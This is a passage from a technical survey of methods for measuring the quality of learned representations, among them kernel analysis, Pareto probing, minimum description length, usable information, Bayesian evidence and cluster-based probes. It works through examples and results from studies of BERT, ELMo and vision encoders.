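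The formula gives all $n$ errors without training $n$ separate models. It is a case of a general rule for any method whose predictions are a fixed matrix $S$ times the labels:

$$e_i = \frac{Y_i - \hat Y_i}{1 - S_{ii}}.$$

The number $S_{ii}$ is the weight of an example's own label in its prediction. If it is close to 1, the prediction is almost a copy of the label, so the rule enlarges the remaining error to compensate. For ridge regression, $I - S = \lambda(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$, so the penalty $\lambda$ cancels and leaves the formula above.

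Braun and colleagues had already applied the same rule to the first $k$ components in 2008. In that case, the average of $S_{ii}$ is $k/n$. Using this average for every example gives a common approximation called generalised cross-validation, which divides the fitted error by $(1-k/n)^2$. It changes the accuracies for A and B as follows.

| Components $k$ | A, fitted | A, corrected | B, fitted | B, corrected |
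|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.10 | −0.60 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −2.20 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −10.20 |
| 4 | 1.00 | undefined | 1.00 | undefined |

A now does best with two components, and B never does better than predicting zero. Four examples are too few for a real estimate, but the correction works the same way on large datasets. In the 2014 study, simple models of the early visual areas scored close to 0 at every level of complexity.

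Cadieu and colleagues chose the best of 32 kernel widths at each of 56 penalties, and the best width increased as the penalty became very weak. A wider kernel gives a smoother fit, so it partly made up for the weaker penalty and kept the new curves level where they would otherwise have fallen. As a result, $1/\lambda$ does not fully describe the complexity of the fit. This had little effect on the study's ranking, since a linear SVM gave a similar one.

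### The kernel is still a choice

A Gaussian kernel rests on the same assumption as a nearest-neighbour probe, so rotating the features does not change the curve, but rescaling one of them can.

The earlier four-point example shows both the strength and the weakness of kernel analysis. Its label is the product $x_1x_2$, which lies entirely in the last of the four components for every kernel width, so the area is 0.25. Recoding the points as $(x_1, x_1x_2)$ moves the label to the second component if the second feature has a slightly larger scale than the first, giving an area of 0.75, and to the third component if its scale is slightly smaller, giving an area of 0.50. Kernel analysis correctly scores the recoded points as easier to classify, although the recoding adds no information. But it also gives different scores to the two scalings, which a linear probe without a penalty would classify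 equally well.

The kernel's width also affects the curve. Braun and colleagues found that a kernel too wide for the data makes a problem look simple but noisy, while one too narrow makes it look complex and almost noise-free. Montavon and colleagues found that width had only a small effect in the networks they analysed in 2011. They present the choice of kernel as a way to state explicitly what counts as simple. For instance, a Gaussian kernel treats a shifted photograph as very different from the original, so an evaluator who considers shifts trivial should choose another kernel.

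Two curves can also cross and still have the same area. Alignments of 0.60, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.30 give an area of 0.74, as do alignments of 0.30, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.10. The first representation is twice as accurate with one component, 0.60 to 0.30, but the second is more accurate with two, 0.75 to 0.65. Montavon and colleagues expect crossings when an encoder concentrates the label information in fewer components but loses some of it, which they consider typical of lossy feature extractors. Which representation is better then depends on how complex a classifier the user can train, so comparing them requires the full curves.

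### Pareto probing

Kernel analysis varies the complexity of one kind of classifier. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) instead trains many probes on each representation and plots each probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form a frontier, and the area under it, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarizes the results for that representation.

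They measured complexity in two main ways. For linear probes, they used the nuclear norm of the weight matrix, which is the sum of its singular values and tends to be small when the probe relies on few directions. For neural networks with up to five hidden layers, they shuffled the labels and measured how many of them the probe could memorise. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, this method gives each occurrence of a word its own random label and measures accuracy on the training set.

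In part-of-speech tagging for Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot codes and fastText's context-free vectors surprisingly gave higher accuracy than BERT at every nuclear norm. As in the earlier comparison of BERT with fastText, Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the task is too easy. A simple probe can do little more than recognise the word, which is trivial with a one-hot code.

The complexity measure may also have contributed. Multiplying all the features by 10 lets a probe make the same predictions with weights a tenth as large, which lowers its nuclear norm. The one-hot vectors were trained together with the probe, unlike the other representations, so they could grow to make up for small weights. This would not explain fastText's advantage, because its vectors stayed fixed.

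BERT did much better on a harder task, working out the grammatical structure of whole sentences. The table gives the hypervolumes when complexity is measured by a classifier's ability to memorise shuffled labels. The random representation assigns each word an arbitrary vector.

| Language | One-hot | Random | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
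| Finnish | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Marathi | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

BERT leads in every language except Marathi. In English, fastText is only 0.01 ahead of random vectors, so its lead over the one-hot code is weak evidence about what it learned.

Pareto probing can compare linear and nonlinear probes on one plot, which kernel analysis cannot do. However, the evaluator has to train dozens of probes per representation and choose a measure of complexity. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of measure affects the findings. They also advise against reporting the hypervolume without the curves, since that would reduce the analysis to a single number again.

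### Eigenvalues, label alignment and generalisation

Later theory explains when a higher kernel-analysis curve means better predictions. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived the expected test error of kernel ridge regression using methods from statistical physics. Let $\eta_i$ be the kernel's eigenvalues over the whole data distribution and $a_i$ the label alignments. Without label noise, the error after $n$ examples, as a fraction of the error before training, is

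$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_i a_i\left(\frac{\kappa}{\kappa + n\eta_i}\right)^2,$$

where

$$\kappa = \lambda + \sum_i\frac{\kappa\,\eta_i}{\kappa+n\eta_i}, \qquad \gamma = \sum_i\frac{n\,\eta_i^2}{(\kappa+n\eta_i)^2}.$$

The term in brackets shrinks fastest for large eigenvalues, so kernel regression learns the leading components first. Canatar and colleagues measure how well a kernel suits a task by the cumulative sum of the alignments, which is the curve that kernel analysis estimates. If two tasks share a kernel and data, and one task's curve is higher throughout, that task has a lower relative error for every number of examples. In their experiments, the curve for telling handwritten 0s from 1s rose faster than the curve for telling 8s from 9s, and the error also fell faster, although the eigenvalues were almost the same for both tasks.

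But two encoders usually have different eigenvalues, so the guarantee no longer applies. The original form of kernel analysis uses the eigenvalues only to order the components. Suppose two representations each have two components, with half the label alignment in each, so their curves are identical. The first has eigenvalues 0.1 and 0.001, and the second has 0.1 and 0.05. With 10 examples and $\lambda = 0.09$, the formula gives a remaining error of 46 per cent for the first and 2 per cent for the second, because ridge regression has hardly begun to fit the first representation's weaker component. Another advantage of the 2014 version is that ridge regression accounts for this difference by shrinking each component according to its eigenvalue.

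*More Than a Toy* (2022) tested this kind of theory on features from large vision networks. Using only the training data, generalised cross-validation accurately predicted how well kernel ridge regression would generalise. Pretrained features did better than those of randomly initialised networks because they were better aligned with the labels. The pretrained features' eigenvalues decayed less favourably, so a ranking based on eigenvalues alone would have put the random features first.

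Researchers also combine eigenvalues and alignments into one number. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses centred kernel alignment to follow a network's last layer during training. For a single set of labels with mean zero, and a kernel matrix centred in the same way with eigenvalues $l_i$, this equals

$$\frac{\sum_i l_i a_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i l_i^2}}.$$

This measure resembles the area under the kernel-analysis curve, but weights each component by its eigenvalue instead of its rank. It takes little enough computation to use at every checkpoint, but it does not show how accuracy changes with complexity.

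*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to linear probes. A linear probe can be accurate on any sufficiently rich set of features, even random ones, so high accuracy does not show whether the relevant directions dominate the representation or make up a small part of it. The paper proposes three tests to distinguish these cases, one of which is spectral concentration. Six pretrained vision transformers, tested on generated images with known properties, had more structure than random features but much less than a representation dominated by those properties would have.

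## Measuring how much data or information a classifier needs

Kernel analysis measures how accuracy changes as the classifier becomes more complex. A learning curve shows how a probe's test loss changes as it gets more labels. The evaluator trains the probe on 10 examples, then 100, then 1,000, and plots the test loss each time. Whitney and colleagues use this curve to compare measures of representation quality, since each measure is either a point on the curve or an area bounded by it.

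### Points and areas on a learning curve

Let $L(n)$ be the expected test loss of a probe trained on $n$ labelled examples, and let $\varepsilon$ be a target loss that the evaluator chooses. The loss is cross-entropy, measured in bits when the logarithm has base 2.

| Measure | Formula | On the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss (or accuracy) | $L(n)$ | vertical slice at $n$ |
| Description length | $\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} L(i)$ | area up to $n$ |
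| Sample complexity | $\min\{n : L(n)\le\varepsilon\}$ | horizontal slice at $\varepsilon$ |
| Surplus description length | $\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\max(0,\,L(i)-\varepsilon)$ | area above $\varepsilon$ |

In an invented example, two loss curves describe a task with two equally common classes. A probe trained on no labels has a loss of 1 bit, and both curves stay flat after eight examples.

| $n$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
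|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Representation B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A probe learns quickly from A but stops improving early. It learns slowly from B and ends up with a third of the loss.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at $n=2$ | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Loss at $n=8$ | 0.3 | 0.1 |
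| Description length at $n=8$ | 3.4 bits | 3.8 bits |
| Sample complexity, $\varepsilon=0.4$ | 2 | 4 |
| Sample complexity, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | never reached | 5 |
| Surplus description length, $\varepsilon=0.4$ | 0.7 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Surplus description length, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | infinite | 2.4 bits |

The curves meet at four examples, and B has the lower loss from then on. At eight examples, A still has the shorter description length, because that measure adds up all the earlier losses. B's description length becomes shorter only at the eleventh label. Sample complexity and surplus description length do not change if the evaluator collects more labels, but their ranking depends on the target loss. A ranks first at a target of 0.4, and B ranks first at 0.2.

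### Sending labels in as few bits as possible

Description length gets its name from a problem in communication. Alice has the features and the labels, Bob has only the features, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. An online code does this in five steps.

1. Alice and Bob agree on a probe, its random seed and its training procedure.
2. Alice sends the first block of labels with a uniform code, which costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ classes.
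3. Both of them train the probe on all the labels sent so far.
4. Alice encodes the next block using the probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. Bob can decode it because he has an identical probe.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has every label.

If the blocks end at examples $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, and $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total is

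$$t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2 p_i(y_j\mid z_j).$$

This approximates the area under the learning curve with a few wide steps, so the evaluator trains about ten probes instead of one per example.

Alice never sends the probe's weights, yet Bob finishes with a trained probe. The number of bits attributable to the probe itself is the total Alice sends minus the number needed to encode the labels with the final probe. For the invented curves at $n=8$, that is $3.4 - 8\times0.3 = 1.0$ bits for A and $3.8 - 8\times0.1 = 3.0$ bits for B. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses this difference as the description length of the final model. For years this rested on an informal argument, but *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that a difference of this kind is an upper bound on a code length for the trained parameters.

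In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov applied the online code to ELMo's layers, using Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tags and random control tags. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. A uniform code for the 950,028 training labels would take about 5.2 million bits. The table gives accuracies, along with description lengths in thousands of bits.

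| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags take 1.7 times as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov tried ten probe sizes on this layer. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of the sizes, but description length was shorter for the real tags at all ten. Some of the difference in description length would appear with any representation, because the sender has to transmit each word's arbitrary tag at least once.

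The comparison between layers 1 and 2 is better evidence because the labels are the same. Their accuracies differ by 0.2 points, and which layer scores higher depends on the random seed. With one seed, layer 2 scored 97.48 per cent and layer 1 scored 97.38, while with another, layer 2 scored 97.31 and layer 1 scored 97.48. Layer 2 needs 20 per cent more bits than layer 1, and the two description lengths stayed well apart over five seeds.

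Description length does not always separate representations more sharply than accuracy. In a second experiment, Voita and Titov compared trained ELMo with a version that had random weights above the word vectors. For parts of speech, layer 1 reached 97.8 per cent accuracy with training and 95.7 without. Without training, the error rate almost doubled, from 2.2 to 4.3 per cent, while the description length rose by about half, from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. For labelling phrases by type, the description length rose more than the error rate, by 90 per cent compared with 65.

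They also measured description length with a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly. Each weight gets a probability distribution instead of an exact value. If $q$ is the distribution over all the weights, the cost is

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(w)\bigr] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r),$$

where $\mathcal{L}(w)$ is the number of bits that the labels cost under a probe with weights $w$, and $r$ is a prior that Alice and Bob agreed on. The second term, a measure of how far $q$ is from the prior, is the price of the weights. Weights that do not need to be precise are cheap to send. Training this code also removes unneeded units from the probe. On layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 inputs to its last two weight layers out of 1,000 each, and the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260.

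The two codes gave similar results in most cases, which is reassuring because earlier work on images had found that variational codes compress poorly. However, Voita and Titov's conclusion that trained layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on all seven of their tasks is true only of the variational code. The online code is slightly shorter for layer 2 on named entities and on relations between words. The codes also disagree on the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The variational code is shorter for the untrained layer 2 than for the trained one (54,300 bits to 56,800), while the online code is longer (65,000 bits to 55,000).

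### Usable information

Mutual information allows the predictor unlimited computation, which is why it cannot grow when an encoder processes its input. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* restricts the predictor instead. The evaluator chooses a set $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, such as all logistic regressions. Each predictor gives a probability for every label, and the set has to include predictors that ignore the features. The theory compares the lowest loss possible with the features $Z$ to the lowest loss possible without them, written $\varnothing$:

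$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\bigr] - \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 f[Z](Y)\bigr].$$

This is the usable information. It equals mutual information if $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor.

The earlier four-point example, with the label $y = x_1x_2$, shows how recoding the inputs can increase usable information. Let $\mathcal V$ be logistic regression, whose loss on a point is $\log_2(1+e^{-m})$ with $m = y(w\cdot x+b)$. Since $yx_1 = x_2$ and $yx_2 = x_1$, and $x_1$, $x_2$ and $y$ all average zero over the four points, $m$ averages zero for any $w$ and $b$. The loss is a convex function of $m$, so its average is at least its value at $m=0$, which is 1 bit. The features therefore don't help, so the usable information is zero. After recoding the points as $(x_1, x_1x_2)$, the second feature is the label, and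 the loss approaches zero as its weight grows. Usable information rises from zero to one bit, while mutual information stays at one bit.

The result depends on the choice of $\mathcal V$. Suppose $\mathcal V$ contains thresholds that give one fixed probability on each side of a line. The best threshold on the original points separates $(+1,+1)$ from the other three. It gives probability 1 to the correct label for $(+1,+1)$ and probability two thirds to the more common label among the other three. Its average loss is 0.69 bits, so the usable information is 0.31 bits instead of zero.

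As *Data Checklist* (2024) notes, the increase does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the recoding only makes existing information easier to use. The theory also captures asymmetries that mutual information misses. If $h$ is a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, a predictor with limited computing time can predict $h(X)$ from $X$ but not $X$ from $h(X)$.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, whose estimators tend to have large bias or variance in high dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove that if all log-probabilities lie between $-B$ and $B$, the estimate from $N$ examples is, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, within

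$$4\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

of the true value. Here $\mathfrak{R}_N$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the allowed predictors can fit random noise, and it usually shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. The guarantee is loose in practice. With $B=5$, $\delta=0.05$ and 10,000 examples, the second term alone is 0.24 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), which is more than the gap between many encoders.

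Usable information is the loss without features minus the loss that the learning curve approaches with unlimited labels, provided that training finds the best allowed predictor. For the invented curves, it is 0.7 bits for A and 0.9 bits for B. It does not depend on how many labels the probe needs to approach that final loss, so it would not show a reversal like the one between SwAV and MSN when labels became scarce.

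Recent papers use the idea mainly to interpret their scores. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) trains a decoder to reconstruct each layer's input, and treats the result as relative to that decoder rather than as an estimate of Shannon information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single examples, whose score is negative if the model would have predicted better without the input.

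### Choosing a target loss

Whitney and colleagues object to description length because, like accuracy, its ranking of two representations can change as the dataset grows. In their example, each input $x$ is a string of $d$ bits, and its label is 1 if $x$ and a hidden $d$-bit string $s$ both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. The first representation is a single noisy copy of the label, wrong with probability $\alpha$. The second is the raw input.

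A probe on the noisy copy has accuracy $1-\alpha$ for any number of labels. A probe on the raw input does little better than guessing until it has $d$ linearly independent examples, after which it can solve for $s$ exactly and makes no more mistakes. If $d=100$ and $\alpha=0.1$, a probe with 50 labels has 90 per cent accuracy on the noisy copy and about 50 per cent on the raw input. With 110 labels, the examples determine $s$ with a probability of about 99.9 per cent, so the probe is almost always more accurate on the raw input.

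With the noisy copy, each label adds 0.47 bits to the description length. With the raw input, the labels add 100 bits in total, one for each bit of $s$, and any after that add none. The noisy copy therefore has the shorter description up to about 210 labels, although the raw input gives better predictions from about 100.

The same thing happened in an experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Whitney and colleagues compared the raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, and the features of a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress and regenerate the digits without labels. The probe had two hidden layers of 512 units, and all features had mean zero and variance one. The losses and lengths below are in nats, and the target $\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

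| | CIFAR-10 network | Pixels | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 784 | 784 | 8 |
| Test loss, 60 labels | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Description length, 60 labels | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| Test loss, 31,936 labels | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Description length, 31,936 labels | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| Surplus description length | 261 | 1,837 | more than 1,705 |
| Sample complexity | 3,395 | 31,936 | more than 31,936 |

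The VAE has the lowest test loss with 60 labels and the highest with 31,936. It has few features, so a probe can learn from a handful of examples, but those features seem to leave out details that matter when there are many labels. The pixels end with a lower test loss than the VAE but a longer description length, because description length also counts the losses from when labels were few and the VAE was ahead.

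The last two rows give the values for 31,936 labels. With only 60 labels, none of the representations reaches the target, so the sample complexity of all three is "more than 60". Whitney and colleagues count this as an advantage of their measures, because an evaluator with too little data to solve the task gets a lower bound instead of a premature ranking. Even with 31,936 labels, the VAE's surplus description length is known only to be above 1,705, so it could be higher or lower than the 1,837 for pixels. The pixels do have a lower sample complexity than the VAE, since they have reached the target and the VAE has not.

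Whitney and colleagues repeated the comparison on ELMo's layers with the same part-of-speech task and probe as Voita and Titov.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss, 461 labels | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Description length, 461 labels | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Test loss, 474,838 labels | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Description length, 474,838 labels | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
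| Surplus description length | more than 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
| Sample complexity | more than 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

Description length ranks the word vectors of layer 0 first with 461 labels and last with 474,838. Layers 1 and 2 have almost the same final loss, but layer 2 needs about twice as many labels to reach the target loss of 0.1. The factor of two is approximate because sample complexity is the smallest tested dataset size at which the loss was below the target. It also depends on the choice of target, which is just above the final losses, where the curves are nearly flat. A target of 0.085 would have given only a lower bound on the sample complexity of layer 2.

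If $\varepsilon$ is lower than the uncertainty about the label that remains when the input is known, no probe can reach it and both measures are infinite. For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as $\varepsilon$, which guarantees that the target is achievable. An engineer can take the target from the product's requirements. If a detector has to be right in 80 per cent of video frames, the best encoder is the one that reaches 80 per cent with the fewest labels.

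Estimating either measure requires assuming that more labels never raise the expected loss. The experiments used between 10 and 20 dataset sizes, and the ELMo evaluation took about an hour on one graphics processor. To allow for sampling error, the paper's formal algorithm is stricter than its experiments and treats a value as complete only if the measured loss has fallen to $\varepsilon/2$. Under that rule, all the ELMo values would be lower bounds.

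Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, remove the need to choose a target by subtracting the final model's test loss from each term. This gives 1.0 bits for curve A and 3.0 for curve B, as calculated above. They designed the measure to show how much a language model learns during fine-tuning, and it would be a poor way to rank frozen encoders. A low value can mean that the probe learned the task quickly or that it learned nothing. They prove that the expected value is zero for random labels.

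### Bayesian evidence for probes

So far, the evaluator has had to choose the probe. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, score each combination of representation and probe, and then compare representations using the best probe for each. Their score is the Bayesian evidence, the probability that a probe gives to the observed labels before it has seen any of them. For a probe with architecture and prior $P$ and weights $\theta$, it is

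$$p(y_{1:n}\mid z_{1:n}, P) = \int p(y_{1:n}\mid z_{1:n},\theta)\,p(\theta\mid P)\,d\theta.$$

The evidence is low for a probe that could have fitted almost any set of labels. For example, if a probe's prior is spread equally over eight rules, and exactly one of them gets all ten binary labels right, the evidence is 1/8. A more flexible probe might be able to produce all 1,024 possible labelings and give each the same prior probability. It also contains a rule that fits perfectly, but its evidence is 1/1,024, the same as for guessing every label at random.

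Evidence and description length are closely related. The rules of probability give

$$-\log_2 p(y_{1:n}\mid z_{1:n},P) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i\mid y_{1:i-1}, z_{1:n},P),$$

which is the length of an online code whose predictions average over all weights that remain plausible. The two probes in the example have description lengths of 3 and 10 bits. It follows that evidence can also change its ranking as $n$ grows.

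Immer and colleagues tested linear probes and networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 units on 28 language tasks, adjusting the regularisation strength to maximise the evidence. Random vectors never scored higher than trained representations. A linear probe was always best for the random vectors, presumably because it can only predict the most common class from them. For the trained representations, a nonlinear probe was usually best in tasks on single words and pairs of words.

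BERT's vectors had the highest evidence for the relation between two words in every language tested, and for grammatical case in every language except Turkish. FastText did better for tense and for all single-word tasks in Turkish. Immer and colleagues suggest that fastText does well in Turkish because it builds its vectors from parts of words, and Turkish words contain long chains of endings. These results also help explain fastText's apparent lead over BERT in Pimentel and colleagues' Turkish test, since a representation that contains less information can still be easier to learn from.

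Model evidence also showed that simple probes can overfit. For German parts of speech, weakening the regularisation of a linear probe on BERT lowered the evidence and widened the gap between training and test loss. When each weight had its own regularisation strength, the best linear probe for English had a large group of weights close to zero.

On whole sentences, the language model T5 performed best, but on several tasks the evidence hardly differed between representations, and on two of those it was not much higher than for random vectors. Immer and colleagues attribute this to averaging all the word vectors in a sentence, so these results are a poor measure of the encoders.

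Evidence depends on the prior, which is its main weakness. If the first probe in the example had eight more rules that fit none of the data, its evidence would halve, although its predictions after training would be the same. *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison* (2026) points out that widening a prior without limit can make the evidence for any model vanishingly small, so arbitrary priors lead to arbitrary comparisons. *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control* (2026) notes that the complexity defined by the prior may not be the kind that matters for the task. Tuning the regularisation reduces the dependence on the prior because it sets the prior's width from the data, but the evaluator still chooses the prior's shape and the list of architectures.

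### Combining several learning algorithms

Whitney and colleagues concede that every measure on the learning curve depends on the learning algorithm and its settings. In the parity example, the raw input outperforms the noisy copy with enough labels only if the probe solves systems of equations in binary arithmetic. Logistic regression on the raw input would stay at about 50 per cent accuracy with any number of labels, so the noisy copy would always do better. Voita and Titov found stable results across a much narrower range of probes, since all ten were neural networks with one or two hidden layers and the same optimiser. Donoway and colleagues regard the dependence as useful, because training procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information from data, but they advise holding the algorithm fixed in comparisons.

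As a remedy, Whitney and colleagues propose combining several algorithms. Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023) do this with description length in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*. They train many probes on the same stream of labelled examples. Before each new label, they average the probes' predictions, giving more weight to probes that have predicted well. The weights can shift as data accumulate, so a linear probe can have the most weight at first and a deep network later.

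If the invented curves belonged to two probes on the same representation, using A for four labels and then B would cost 2.9 bits, compared with 3.4 for A alone and 3.8 for B. This leaves out the cost of not knowing in advance which probe to use and when to switch. For $K$ probes, $N$ labels and $m-1$ switches, that cost is at most about

$$m\log_2 K + (m-1)\log_2\frac{N}{m-1}.$$

With eight probes, 10,000 labels and one switch, the overhead is 19 bits. This would cancel the saving on eight labels but is negligible for a dataset whose description length is thousands of bits.

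Li and colleagues evaluated six image encoders on the 19 datasets of the VTAB benchmark, using linear probes and networks with up to seven hidden layers. The table gives each encoder's average rank, where 1 is best. "Labels" means the encoder trained on labelled images.

| Encoder | Linear accuracy | Best network's accuracy | Description length with switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | 2.26 | 1.84 | 1.89 |
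| BYOL, ResNet-50 | 2.37 | 2.63 | 2.53 |
| MAE, ViT-B/16 | 3.84 | 3.24 | 3.79 |
| Labels, ViT-B/16 | 4.18 | 4.21 | 4.16 |
| SimCLR, ResNet-50 | 4.53 | 4.63 | 4.21 |
| Labels, ResNet-50 | 3.82 | 4.45 | 4.42 |

The ResNet-50 trained with labels ranks third under linear probes and last under the combined measure. However, a difference between two average ranks must be at least about 1.89 to be statistically significant, and no two encoders that swap places in the table differ by that much. DINO and BYOL lead in all three columns, so for these encoders the combined measure mostly confirms the accuracy results.

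Which probe predicted best is more informative. For ordinary photographs, a linear probe or a network with one hidden layer was usually enough. Tasks such as counting objects or estimating distances needed deeper networks, often with three to seven hidden layers. In one set of medical images, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch outperformed a linear probe on BYOL's features after about 150,000 examples. On ImageNet, fine-tuning the encoder helped only after about 800,000 examples.

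Switching removes the need to choose one probe in advance, but the result still depends on which probes are included and how they are trained. In the parity example, adding more neural networks would probably not help if none of them could learn to solve the equations. Li and colleagues also measure description length up to the end of each dataset, so their ranking can change with the number of labels. Surplus description length was meant to solve this problem. An engineer who can only deploy a linear classifier should not choose an encoder by a score that comes mostly from deep networks.

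### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Description length is the most widely used of these measures in recent work. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) adopts it because the results of ordinary probes depend heavily on their settings. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses it to test explanations of a model's answers. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online code to Chronos, a model for time series, and as a control uses random labels that never recur.

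Researchers have used surplus description length more in theory than to rank encoders. Donoway and colleagues use it in their work on fine-tuning, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) discusses it as a forerunner of its own account of information for learners with limited computation.

Other researchers report several points on the learning curve. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) compares sparse autoencoders using 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 64 and 256 labelled documents per class. It gives every method the same labelled subsets, repeats the test with five random draws, and averages accuracy over the logarithm of the number of labels. The range from 64 to 256 documents has a quarter of the weight in this average, but would have three quarters in a description length, which counts every example equally. Two methods whose learning curves cross could therefore rank differently under the two measures.

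*Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tests whether pretraining helps most when labels are scarce, as is commonly expected, across 23 configurations of encoders for brain recordings. With attention-based probes, pretraining raised the average score by 0.063 with 32 labels per class, 0.069 with 128, and 0.070 with all the labels. The advantage did not grow as labels became scarcer, which an evaluation at only one of these sizes could not have shown.

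## Measures that train no classifier

Learning curves and description lengths still require training a classifier, which adds randomness. In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) trained each of their probes ten times to classify English prepositions by meaning, and the accuracy of one small network varied by 7.9 points between runs. They and other researchers therefore compute scores directly from the positions of examples in feature space. These scores avoid the randomness of training, but each relies on assumptions, for instance about which distances matter or how the features are scaled.

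### Clusters that a plane can separate

Zhou and Srikumar's method, DirectProbe, is meant to describe all the classifiers that fit the training labels instead of choosing one. These classifiers can't all be listed, but their decision boundaries must all pass through the gaps between groups of examples with different labels, so DirectProbe searches for those groups.

1. Treat every training example as a cluster.
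2. Find the two closest clusters with the same label, measuring the distance between their centres.
3. Merge them, unless the merged cluster would overlap one with a different label.
4. Repeat until no more clusters can merge.

Two clusters do not overlap if some plane separates them, meaning that there are weights $w$ and an offset $b$ with $w\cdot z + b \ge 1$ for every example in one cluster and $w\cdot z + b \le -1$ for every example in the other. Solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, shows whether such $w$ and $b$ exist.

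If the number of clusters equals the number of labels, a plane can separate any two classes. In part-of-speech tagging with 17 labels, four of the five encoders tested had exactly 17 clusters, while RoBERTa-large had 1,487. These counts exaggerate the difference between the encoders, because a linear SVM fitted 99.97 per cent of RoBERTa-large's training labels, all but about five of 16,860. On new data, the best classifier on RoBERTa-large's features was also slightly more accurate (94.3 per cent) than the best one on the features of BERT-base (94.1 per cent), which had 17 clusters.

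A low cluster count can be just as uninformative. On the preposition task, all five encoders had one cluster for each of the 46 labels. But the labels averaged only 93 training examples each, and each encoder had at least 768 features. By Cover's count, a plane can separate two classes of that size however the examples are labelled.

DirectProbe also measures the distance between clusters. After fine-tuning BERT-base for part-of-speech tagging, the smallest distance between clusters with different labels rose from 0.30 to 0.77, and the best classifier's accuracy rose from 93.6 to 96.0 per cent. Both rose on all five tasks. However, some of the increase in distance may come from larger feature values, because multiplying every feature by ten also multiplies every distance by ten. Distances are also not comparable between tasks. Before fine-tuning, the preposition task had the largest minimum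 distance, 0.78, but the lowest accuracy, 77.5 per cent.

Within a task, the distances between labels help to predict which labels a classifier will confuse. For relations between pairs of nouns, 20 of the 45 pairs of labels had distances in the lowest third of the range, and these 20 pairs accounted for 93 per cent of the best classifier's errors.

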